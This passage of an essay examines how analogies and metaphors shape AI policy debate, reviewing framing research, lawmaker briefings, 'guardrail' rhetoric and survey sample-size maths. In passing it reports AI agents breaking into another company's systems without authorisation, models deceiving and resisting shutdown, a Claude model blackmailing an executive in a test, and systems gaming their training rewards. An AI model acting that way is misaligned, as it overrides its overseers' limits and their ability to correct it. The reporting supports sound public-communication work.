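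Maas discusses the utility comparison only for data, where it suggests public investment and new institutions to look after the data. Applied to AI as a whole, the comparison would lead a regulator to ask whether everyone can get reliable access at a fair price. That is a reasonable question, but the way to provide such access may well be to build more AI.

For a speaker worried about loss of control, the pathogen comparison best illustrates when rules should start, because the rules for dangerous pathogens apply inside the laboratory. David Manheim strongly objected to regulating AI the way governments regulate pathogens. A speaker can respect that objection by using the comparison only to make the point about timing: "I mention pathogens because those rules start before anything leaves the building. The tests would have to be different."

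### Maas's five stages

Maas describes five stages at which metaphors affect what happens to a technology.

1. They shape innovation. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners denounced cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", and philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines. Soviet scientists came to see computers only as tools to think with, and their Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.
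2. They shape the study of a technology's impacts. Comparing software code to legal text encouraged legal scholars to study what code does to society, as well as how it works.
3. They shape the agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines emphasised the terrible injuries these weapons cause, which helped them win international support. The same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".
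4. They shape policymaking. Early debates about nanotechnology drew heavily on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms.
5. They shape how courts and legislatures treat a technology. American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. A court that compares a chatbot to a search engine may extend some of that protection to its developer, while a court that sees the chatbot as creating its own content may hold the developer liable.

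Someone briefing a legislator works mostly at the third and fourth stages, but the words they use can carry over into the fifth. Maas notes that judges often give a legal term its ordinary meaning, so "frontier AI" in a statute may not mean what experts meant by it. A metaphor that works well in a meeting can therefore cause problems in a bill, where a plain definition is safer.

### Korea and the decision to fight in Vietnam

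Leaders also use comparisons in private to choose between options. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American leaders did this. Khong argued that a historical analogy helps leaders define the situation they face, judge the stakes and find a policy. It also helps them judge whether each option would work, whether it would be morally right and what could go wrong.

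In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers compared Vietnam with Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, and with Korea, where American troops had helped drive back an invasion from the north. The Munich analogy implied that giving way would lead to a bigger war. The Korean analogy implied that intervention could succeed, but also that going too far might bring in China, as it had in 1950. Khong argues that the Korean analogy was the most influential, and that it explains why Johnson escalated gradually when he could have withdrawn or bombed much more heavily. Because the analogies explain the particular option Johnson chose, and not just the decision to fight, Khong rejects the objection that leaders decide first and find analogies afterwards.

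George Ball, a senior State Department official, told his colleagues that South Vietnam was not South Korea. In Korea, the United States had a United Nations mandate, a stable government to defend and an enemy army that had openly crossed a border. Ball thought the better comparison was with the French, who had lost their war in Vietnam after the siege of Dien Bien Phu in 1954. He lost the argument even though he had written out the disanalogies and found a rival source, as the six-step procedure recommends.

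Khong's list of tasks is useful for separating the claims combined in a single comparison. An official who calls AI "the next Manhattan Project" has described the situation, said how much is at stake, proposed a crash programme and implied that it will succeed. Someone has to separate these claims before a listener can accept the stakes and reject the forecast.

A column from the Daily Caller News Foundation compares AI policy to the Vietnam War. It recalls the domino theory, the belief that if one country fell to communism its neighbours would follow, and argues that today's equivalent is the idea that superintelligence is easy to control and that China wants it. The war shows how much harm a false assumption about an opponent can do, but judging whether today's assumption is false requires evidence about AI and China, which the comparison can't provide.

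### Race, journey and war

Daniel Stone, who credits the greenhouse metaphor with making the public understand climate change, has studied how people talk about AI. His sample contains about 300,000 words from the EU, the UK and the US. Much of it comes from committee hearings, where legislators hear from every side, and he added social media comments to represent the public. He presented the results in a talk at Cambridge in August 2024.

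| Who is speaking | Frames they often use |
|---|---|
| Industry | Race, very consistently |
| Civil servants | Journey, fairly consistently |
| Advocates and academics | War, journey, ecosystem, building and many others |
| Political leaders | Building, journey, war |
| Legislators | War, journey, machine |
| The public | War, myth, machine, transaction |

Describing AI development as a race implies that the prize is worth winning and that the race has already begun. It leaves room for rules about running fairly, but nobody asks whether to run at all. When it is described as a journey, officials "take steps" and "reach milestones" without saying where they are going. Stone thinks this puts civil servants at a disadvantage in front of a committee, because legislators hear both them and the companies talk about moving forward and conclude that they agree, even though only the companies have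 named a destination.

In the war frame, something precious is under attack and everyone must defend it. According to Stone, this frame needs a believable enemy and a picture of victory, and advocates rarely provide either. Some blame Mark Zuckerberg or Sam Altman, others large companies in general, and others AI itself. Stone argues that most people distrust the companies, but not enough to go to war with them, and don't think of AI as having the agency an enemy needs. So they look for someone who could plausibly wage a war and arrive at a foreign state such as China. If China is the enemy, it makes sense to want American companies to win, so the advocates' alarm ends up supporting the companies' race.

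This is a plausible account of how a warning can backfire, and it is worth acting on because the fix is easy. A speaker can say who needs to do what, and what success would look like. But one step in the argument may be out of date. Stone gave his talk two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and listeners may now find it easier to see an AI system as the opponent. A simpler explanation for why people think of China is that politicians keep mentioning it.

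Mentioning China to legislators doesn't have to lead to racing. At a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2025, Beall (2025) told members that the United States was in two races with China, a familiar one for commercial, military and political advantage and an unprecedented one towards superintelligence. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said of both American and Chinese AI that "it should not be released until we know it's safe".

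Beall's approach starts from a phrase the committee already uses, which probably makes it easier for members to accept. But it still calls the dangerous contest a race, and people generally try to win races. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin describes a belief in Washington that whoever first builds self-improving AI will rule the world, and calls it a "false narrative" that drives policy. A speaker who agrees with him should avoid the word "race", while one who thinks the race is real can use it and explain why winning might not help.

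### What a count of metaphors can show

A study of texts can show who uses which words, how consistently they use them and what nobody mentions, but not how the words affected listeners, because everyone in the sample was also hearing many other things. It is also weak evidence about intentions. Stone infers from industry's consistency that companies choose the race frame deliberately, but they might talk about racing because they are competing.

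The results also depend on how the researcher labels each phrase. For *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) sorted 685 metaphors from an existing database into groups by hand, then compared the groups with 82 published studies of political metaphor. This produced 49 frames, made up of 22 main ones, such as journey, and 27 variants, such as race. Stone acknowledges that he used only English-language studies and that nobody has yet tested whether different people would apply the labels the same way.

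Some of his examples of war language may not belong in that category. The paper lists "Deploying AI Safety", but software engineers deploy programs every day without thinking of troops. The talk includes a speaker who told an EU committee that AI could endanger humanity's existence, which is a literal claim about extinction. If a researcher counts such claims as war language, people who warn about existential risk will use the war frame by definition.

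The usual check is to have two people label the same phrases and calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of phrases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people each label 30 of the same 100 phrases as war talk and agree on 80 of the 100. By chance they would agree on $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 58\%$, so kappa is $0.22/0.42$, or about 0.52. This means that 80% agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

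Stone cites an experiment as evidence that metaphors change minds. People read about crime described as either a beast or a virus. Readers of the beast version leaned towards police and prisons, while readers of the virus version leaned more towards social reform. Maas adds, as Stone does not, that most people who read the virus version still chose law-and-order policies. The metaphor changed some readers' answers, but most would have given the same answer either way. The experiment also tested ordinary readers, not legislators, who have staff, parties and voters to consider.

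### What campaigners say worked

ControlAI has briefed far more lawmakers than most campaign groups have. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. The most detailed account of these briefings comes from ControlAI policy adviser Leticia García Martínez, who had met over 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies by May 2025. About 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

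In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask how and has no reason to trust a stranger's answer. She first shows lawmakers the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories, then explains what worries those people. In the dial tests by Engagious, famous names failed to persuade conservative members of the public. Politicians may respond differently because they have to defend their positions in public and can point to a list of Nobel laureates when they do.

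She also looks for phrases that a politician can repeat to a colleague or a constituent, such as "AI is grown, not built." Such phrases matter even more in Washington, where campaigners often meet staffers, who then have to explain the issue to their boss. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes a campaign of 50 to 70 such meetings in May and June 2023.

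"Grown, not built" quickly explains why a system can do something that nobody programmed. García Martínez's follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had written the deception or resistance to shutdown that researchers have observed. But the phrase makes the result sound natural. Companies choose the training data and the rewards, and a legislator deciding who should be liable needs to know that. A speaker could add that farmers grow food and still have to obey food safety law.

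For regulation, she uses ControlAI's comparisons with bridges and aircraft, and adds one with medicines. She sets out the argument behind them, which is that AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors, those sectors have strict safety standards, and so AI should too. This is good practice because an opponent can see which premise to attack. She warns that the conversation can drift to the example itself. A member who once sat on a transport committee may spend ten minutes of a 45-minute meeting talking about bridges.

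One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible next steps earlier. She also says that party mattered less in meetings than she expected, and less than a background in computing or an interest in environmental problems. This slightly supports using the climate comparison with some politicians, despite its drawbacks with a mixed American audience.

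Staffers and MPs had predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) gives a total of 125 by May 2026, and a signing rate of about 48.5% among politicians who met the campaigners and weren't already supporters.

These figures can't show whether any of the comparisons worked. The politicians had agreed to a meeting, and no similar group heard the same briefing without the comparisons. García Martínez says that support became much easier to win after the first 40 or 50 signatures, because members saw trusted colleagues joining. The statement's wording may also have helped. Its first sentence says that scientists and company leaders have called preventing extinction from AI a priority, so a politician could sign it without personally forecasting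 extinction. García Martínez's observations about what confused or surprised people are better evidence about how to explain the risk than the number of signatures.

### What "guardrails" assumes

After talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" on AI were needed. He gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to "minimum guardrails". The two adjectives indicate who would have the guardrails and how many there would be, but not what they would be.

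The guardrail metaphor compares AI development to a car that a rail keeps on the road. It implies that the destination is worthwhile and that the driver wants to stay on the road. It also implies that the driver doesn't need to slow down, because the rail only matters after a mistake. Engineers choose a rail to suit the weight and speed of the traffic they expect, but nobody knows the equivalent figures for a superintelligence. The metaphor fits accidents with familiar technology fairly well. It fits misuse less well, since a malicious driver may aim for a gap in the rail, and it leaves out AI that acts on its own, like a car that steers itself.

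The guardrail metaphor also fits the race frame. Stone quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic telling American senators about companies racing to be first, with regular checkpoints and "appropriate guard rails". In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China would discuss guardrails "because the Chinese are substantially behind us", according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026). Guardrails keep moving traffic on the road, so someone who thinks the safest course is to stop will find it hard to say so in these terms.

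When reporters asked Trump that month which guardrails he meant, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* objected that there are no standard guardrails.

Maas notes that a broad term can let people with different aims support the same programme, which two rival governments may need in order to start talking. The vagueness also lets a politician take both sides of an issue. According to the headline of *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

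China's preferred phrase, reported from the September talks in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), is that AI should stay "always under human control". The phrase names the outcome that people worried about loss of control want, but it doesn't specify which humans would have control or how either country would check that they did.

At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump prefers the new term because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake" (IANS, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents", which presumably could include incidents involving today's systems. A campaigner who asks an American official to ban superintelligence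 may now seem to be asking for a ban on chatbots, and should define the word first.

When an official promises guardrails, a speaker can accept the metaphor and ask what the guardrails would prevent, who would install them and who would inspect them. For example, a committee can write a bill that requires independent tests before a company runs its most capable systems.

### "Training can produce goals nobody intended", for a legislator

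Legislators set targets for public services and hear about it when the targets go wrong, so they already know a good source for this claim:

> Companies train AI by rewarding results, and a system can learn to get the reward in a way nobody intended. You've seen this with targets. When ministers told hospitals in England to deal with emergency patients within four hours, some kept people waiting in ambulances so that the clock wouldn't start, which no minister wanted. The target is like the reward, and the hospital is like the AI. In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's computers during a test, without their developer's authorisation. The hospital comparison shows how a target can go wrong, but not how much damage an AI could do. I'd like you to support independent tests of the most capable systems before companies run them, even inside their own buildings, and a duty to report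 incidents like the one in July.

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described the ambulance queues in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), so a staffer can verify the story. A speaker outside Britain should look for a local example, since most countries have had a school or police target that somebody gamed.

The comparison's one relevant flaw is that hospital managers understood what the target was for and chose to get around it, whereas an AI system may never have learned the target's purpose. The speaker can admit this if somebody raises it, because the claim is only that rewarding a measure can produce behaviour nobody wanted.

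The request at the end is there because a legislator will ask for one. It includes the words "even inside their own buildings" because the break-in happened during a test, and a law about products on sale might not cover tests. A legislator who doubts that AI could cause extinction can still support both measures, as participants in the Engagious tests did.

An explanation of AI risk can sometimes start from a worry the legislator already has. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Representative John McGuire was concerned that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). This is a worry about a system following goals that its user didn't choose, so a speaker would only need to add that its developer might not have chosen them either.

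Others may want answers about the break-in before they discuss training. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's response. With an office like that, the speaker can leave out the hospitals and suggest also asking what the system was rewarded for during training and who outside the company has checked what it learned.

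## Testing a comparison before using it

The comparisons to a pupil who crams for exams and a hospital that games its target are educated guesses about what will work on the public and on legislators. Speakers can test them, but first they need to know how large an effect to look for, because detecting a small effect takes far more people. Judging by experiments on crime, politics and vaccines, a comparison usually changes opinions only slightly.

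### Beasts, viruses and a shrinking effect

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, ran the best-known version of the crime experiment that Stone cites. They gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it, but the statistics were identical. In the beast group, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of the virus group. Only 15 students said the metaphor had influenced them most, while the majority named the statistics.

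Four more experiments tested why this happened. When the reports differed only in the word "beast" or "virus", the gap was still 71% to 54%. When people instead thought of a synonym for one of those words and then read a report without the metaphor, the choice of word made no difference, so the word had to describe crime to have an effect. In another version, people chose what to investigate, and 40% of the beast group picked the police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. That gap disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report. This is some reason to put a comparison early, though the last two experiments each had fewer than 200 participants.

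None of these experiments directly compared the two metaphors with a neutral description of crime. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added one that called crime a "problem". They also tried removing other phrases that might support either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened". In four experiments, the metaphor made no difference. The first three had about 250 people each, too few to rule out a small effect, but the fourth had 1,026. Its average scores, on a scale from 0 to 2 where 2 meant preferring enforcement, were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem.

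Two of the experiments also asked people for their views before they read the text. In the American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15 after reading, whichever word the text used. A researcher who had tested only the beast version, before and after, would have attributed the increase to the word "beast".

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that Steen and colleagues had put one of the five policies in the wrong category. Neighbourhood watch schemes had seemed closer to enforcement in 2011, but by 2014 people rated them closer to social reform. After moving that policy and pooling the data with a new experiment, they found that 34.0% of people who read the beast metaphor chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read the virus metaphor. With the old categories, the pooled effect went in the opposite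 direction. The result is fragile because its direction depends on how one policy is categorised, even if the new category is better.

They also ran a cleaner test in which 521 people chose between only two policies, police patrols and better education. Patrols were the choice of 61.0% of people who read the beast metaphor, compared with 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. Their own analysis, which counted answers that matched the metaphor, just reached statistical significance. A direct comparison of the two percentages, with about 260 people in each group, falls slightly short.

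The gap was 18 points in the first experiment and 4 to 8 points in later work by the same researchers, while Steen and colleagues found no gap. Other results are also mixed. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* reports that it successfully replicated the crime study, but *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* reports no overall effect from describing the pandemic as a war.

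### The average effect

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments on political topics, with 34,783 participants. Each experiment compared a metaphorical message with a non-metaphorical one. The paper measures the effects with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column of the table converts $d$ into the percentage of people who would hold an opinion after reading the metaphorical message, assuming that half would hold it after reading the non-metaphorical one and that opinions follow a bell curve.

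| What the researchers compared | $d$ | Equivalent shift from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All metaphorical messages | 0.11 | 54% |
| Metaphorical words | 0.04 | 52% |
| Metaphorical concepts | 0.22 | 59% |
| Effect on beliefs, such as who is to blame | 0.29 | 61% |
| Effect on attitudes, such as policy preferences | 0.10 | 54% |

A metaphorical concept can organise a whole message without any metaphorical words. For example, a news story can treat an election as a contest of strategy without mentioning battles. An analogy such as the fable of the sparrows is closer to this than to a single metaphorical word, so the larger effect of metaphorical concepts is encouraging for people who use analogies. But a story about strategy contains different facts from a story about policy, and those facts may account for some of that larger effect. On science and education topics, the effect of metaphorical concepts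 was only 0.11.

The true averages may be even lower. Experiments published in journals had an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for dissertations and other sources, which suggests that journals may favour striking results. Brugman and colleagues also found no reliable effect on what people intended to do.

An earlier review, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor a Meta-Analysis* (2002), gives a correlation of 0.07 between metaphor and attitude change, equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.14. The correlation rose to 0.42, a large effect, when a message used a single new metaphor early on, didn't extend it, and applied it to a familiar subject. Superintelligence is unfamiliar, and explaining how a metaphor maps onto it takes several sentences, so speakers shouldn't expect an effect that large. Metaphors had no demonstrable effect on how competent the speaker seemed.

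### Likening a new technology to nature

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles released high in the atmosphere. Like superintelligence, it is a technology that most people know little about, so a comparison might shape their first opinion of it.

*Public Response to Solar Geoengineering* (Bolsen, Palm and Luke, 2023) describes two studies that tested whether comparing geoengineering to nature affects public support. In a British online survey, people were more supportive when the text likened geoengineering to natural processes such as volcanic eruptions. In an American experiment, calling it natural or unnatural had no effect on support for research, but whether people thought it would be fast and cheap did predict their support. It isn't clear why the results differ, because the studies used different wording in different countries,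 and one asked about using the technology while the other asked about studying it. A speaker who borrows a comparison that worked elsewhere should therefore test it again on the intended audience, with the question that matters to them.

Bolsen and colleagues ran their own experiment with fuller messages, built from arguments that appear in American news reports. The messages changed people's beliefs substantially. The researchers checked again about five days later and describe the effect as durable.

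### Experiments on wording about AI

Critics of humanlike language about AI worry that it misleads the public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Betty Li Hou and colleagues tested this on Americans with no background in computer science. They analysed answers from 815 people, 718 of whom had read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, written in either humanlike or plainer language. The humanlike version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer one referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

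The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real effect with how well they fit no effect. The data favoured no effect for 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI, and were inconclusive for the other. With about 360 people per version, the experiment could probably have detected an effect of $d = 0.2$, but it could easily have missed an effect of 0.04, which is typical of metaphorical words.

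Another 97 people read a packet of warnings, which contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google and an account of an experiment in which a Claude model tried to blackmail an executive. Afterwards they thought AI's effect on society was less positive, and they had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was overwhelming for the first change (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and strong for the second (37). The result for loss of control was inconclusive, even though much of the packet was about AI systems acting against people's wishes.

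The packet said that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The result does not show whether this comparison worked, because it was one sentence among several pages of facts, opinions and experiments. To isolate its effect, the researchers would have needed a second packet that left out only that sentence. People also answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading, so some of their apparent loss of confidence in testing may come from the change of questions. The question about society was the same both times.

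Other experiments have varied the whole frame. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports a nationally representative survey in which people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures, including menacing AIs from films, had no effect by themselves. Comparing the two frames doesn't show whether the Pandora's box frame lowered support or the social progress frame raised it.

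Risa Palm and Toby Bolsen, who worked on the geoengineering study, published an experiment on AI with Justin Kingsland in *Science Communication* in 2025. Using mock articles, they concluded that framing affects Americans' support for developing AI. Hou and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason to expect that risk-focused material can change opinions. But articles with different frames usually give readers different things to think about, so metaphor may not be what causes a framing effect.

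Wording may matter more for trust in a particular system. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) had 862 Germans read an article about a medical chatbot. Readers trusted AI more when the article stressed progress rather than risk, and describing the chatbot in machinelike terms increased trust further. The effects were modest.

### A procedure based on FrameWorks' method

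The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a more thorough way to develop comparisons. The institute, an American organisation that studies communication about social issues, drafted metaphors and other frames and showed them to an advisory group of experts. It then held 100 short individual interviews in two rounds, ran six group discussions with six people each, and surveyed 7,867 American adults in three waves. In the surveys, it randomly assigned people to read one of several short messages or to a control group that read nothing.

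The seven metaphors in the first interviews included an amplifier that turns up the volume of bias, a rigged game and a saw whose groove drifts further and further off course. All seven concerned bias in AI, so the results can't show how to explain extinction or loss of control. The method does carry over, and a group that wanted to explain how training can produce unintended goals might adapt it like this:

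1. **Draft several comparisons for one claim.** The candidates might be the cramming pupil, the hospital target, the company with badly chosen bonuses, the literal-minded genie and contraception. Each should be about the same length and include its mapping. An AI researcher and a sceptic should both check them for accuracy.
2. **Interview people one at a time.** The interviewer first asks what they think AI is and how it works, then reads them one comparison and asks them to explain it back.
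3. **Run group discussions.** These show which comparisons people use when they talk to each other, and which ones pull the conversation towards the source, as happened to the ControlAI adviser whose meetings turned into discussions of bridges.
4. **Run a randomised survey.** One group reads nothing, another reads the claim in plain words, and each of the others reads the claim with one of the surviving comparisons.

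The group that reads the plain version is an addition to FrameWorks' method. A control group that reads nothing can show whether a message works, but not whether the comparison contributed to the effect. Steen and colleagues found that readers favored enforcement more after reading about crime, however it was described, and people may likewise become more worried after reading any paragraph about AI.

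Writing a fair version without the metaphor is difficult. Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected that replacing "beast" with "problem" also changes how vivid and severe crime sounds. Before the survey, a separate group can rate how severe each draft sounds, and the writer can revise the drafts until their ratings are close.

The order of the steps is flexible, and FrameWorks itself ran its first survey wave before the group discussions. But interviews are cheap, and they are good at finding misunderstandings. If one listener in five misunderstands a comparison in a particular way, the chance that at least one of ten interviews will reveal it is

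$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

Fifty interviews, the number in each of FrameWorks' rounds, have a 92% chance of revealing a misunderstanding that one person in twenty has. A speaker with no budget can still do ten interviews.

### Retelling, rebuttal and limits

FrameWorks' procedure needs three more checks for arguments about existential risk, because a listener may have to pass the argument on, will probably hear somebody attack it, and can easily take a comparison too far.

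Research on vaccines offers a good model for testing how people retell an explanation. In *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles*, Flusberg, Mackey and Semino (2024) showed 301 Americans answers to five common questions, such as why anyone should take a vaccine that doesn't always prevent infection. Some people read answers with an extended metaphor, such as one comparing a vaccine to a seatbelt or a raincoat, which helps without offering complete protection. Others read the same information without an extended metaphor. Attitudes to vaccines improved slightly, and by a similar amount, in both groups. But when asked how they would answer the question for a friend, people who had read the metaphors wrote longer replies.

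A longer reply isn't necessarily more accurate. For AI comparisons, testers could also show each retelling to someone who hasn't seen the original. The comparison has survived retelling if that person can say that training may reward the wrong thing, but not if they say that AI is lazy or hates its teachers. Campaigners who brief congressional staffers depend on this kind of retelling.

**Rebuttal.** After giving their first answers, participants should read a sceptic's best reply and then answer again, because a comparison that works only until somebody answers it won't be much use in a debate. The reply to the cramming pupil might be that exams work fairly well, and the reply to the tiger cub would be the golden retriever. Bolsen and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which a message about scientific consensus raised support for geoengineering research, but lost its effect when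 readers also heard about the risks. In the AI Impacts poll, too, listing counterarguments made more people lower their estimates than raise them.

The last check is whether readers understand the comparison's limits. Ask them, "What is one important way in which an AI is different from the pupil?" A good answer is that a pupil has wants before starting school, or that a pupil who crams isn't dangerous. "An AI doesn't wear a uniform" is true but irrelevant. The survey can also test for false inferences directly, for example by including the statement "AI systems cheat because they are bored." If readers of the comparison agree with it more often than readers of the plain version, they have learned something false from the comparison.

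### How many people a survey needs

Suppose a survey asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether training could give an AI a goal nobody intended. Let $p_1$ be the share who say yes after the plain version, $p_2$ the share who say yes after the comparison, and $n$ the number of people in each group. Even if the comparison does nothing, the two shares will differ a little by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation:

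$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Researchers usually call a difference significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. They also usually want 80% power, which means that a real effect of the expected size would show up in four surveys out of five. That requires the true difference to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting $p_1 - p_2$ equal to 2.80 standard errors, squaring both sides and solving for $n$ gives

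$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For a move from 50% to 54%, the average effect that Brugman and colleagues found, this is

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{0.25 + 0.2484}{0.04^2} \approx 2{,}440$$

people in each group. A move from 50% to 60% takes only about 385. The difference in the denominator is squared, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people.

Testing several comparisons at once raises the chance that a useless one will look effective. If five useless comparisons each have a 5% chance of looking effective, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will look effective is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. If the comparisons share one control group, the tests aren't independent, and the real figure is somewhat lower. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With five tests, each comparison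 has to pass at the 1% level, where the threshold is 2.58 standard errors, and the multiplier rises from 7.84 to about 11.7.

| Shift to detect | People per group, one comparison | People per group, five comparisons | Total for five comparisons and a plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 9,790 | 14,590 | 87,500 |
| 50% to 54% | 2,440 | 3,640 | 21,800 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 573 | 3,440 |

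Few campaign groups can afford a survey of nearly 22,000 people, so it makes sense to use the interviews to cut the five candidates to one or two. Picking the best of several comparisons that all work is even harder. If the result is 54% with the pupil comparison and 53% with the hospital comparison, telling them apart takes about 39,000 people per group. A survey can show that a comparison is useless or harmful, but if two do about equally well, the speaker may as well choose the more accurate one.

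Asking people the same question before and after reading can reduce the number of participants needed. If their two answers on a rating scale correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answer cuts the required sample roughly in half. But the first question may affect how people read the text, which is why Steen and colleagues dropped it from their third experiment. Researchers should decide on the main question and the number of participants before they see any results. Otherwise they may keep looking until some age group or political party seems to respond.

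### Persuasion and understanding

A comparison persuades people if it changes what they believe or support. They understand the argument if they can state its claim, follow its reasoning and apply it to a new case. Seismic's ranking, the AI Impacts poll and the Engagious dial tests mostly measured appeal or persuasion, so they can't show whether anybody understood the argument better.

A comparison can affect clarity and persuasion differently. In *Exploring metaphor's communicative effects in reasoning on vaccination*, comparing people to bees who must work together to protect the hive changed how understandable readers found an argument about vaccination, but had no detectable effect on whether they agreed with it. Flusberg and colleagues, describing the same study, add that readers found the message more convincing with the metaphor, but were no more likely to say they would get vaccinated.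 Asking readers to rate how understandable a comparison is also doesn't test whether they understand it, because people can feel that they understand a comparison and still get it wrong.

A better test is to give people a problem. After reading about the cramming pupil, for example, they could answer this: "A company rewards a customer-service AI for keeping calls short. What might it learn to do?" Someone who has understood will suggest that the AI might rush callers or hang up on them. The question works equally well for the genie, the hospital and the plain version, so testers can use it to compare all of them.

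To test persuasion, the survey should ask separately whether an outcome is possible and how likely it is. If Matthew Barnett is right that an analogy can show only that something is possible, a good comparison should mainly change the first answer. People who had thought the outcome impossible may reasonably raise their estimate of its likelihood a little. But if a story about a tiger cub raises the average estimate from 10% to 50% without offering any evidence about AI, it has probably persuaded people of more than it can support.

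A test of a comparison should measure both how worried listeners become and how well they understand the argument. Some campaigners may feel that only persuasion matters, because the danger is urgent and a worried voter is useful whether or not they can explain the argument. But a test that measured only worry would favour the tiger cub even if listeners came away thinking that AI systems get hungry. A sceptic may also find it easy to talk such listeners out of their worry by pointing out that software doesn't eat. A test that measured only understanding would miss comparisons that people can explain perfectly but that make them far too confident. A listener who understands the claim and then rejects it for a good reason should count as a success. The same standard applies to sceptics, so someone who calls AI a pen should check whether listeners can say how an AI agent differs from one.

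Tests of understanding also need far fewer participants when the differences are large. Suppose the pupil and the genie are about equally persuasive, but 70% of listeners can say where the comparison with the pupil breaks down and only 40% can do so for the genie. By the same formula, detecting a difference of that size would take only about 40 people per group, though these figures are invented.
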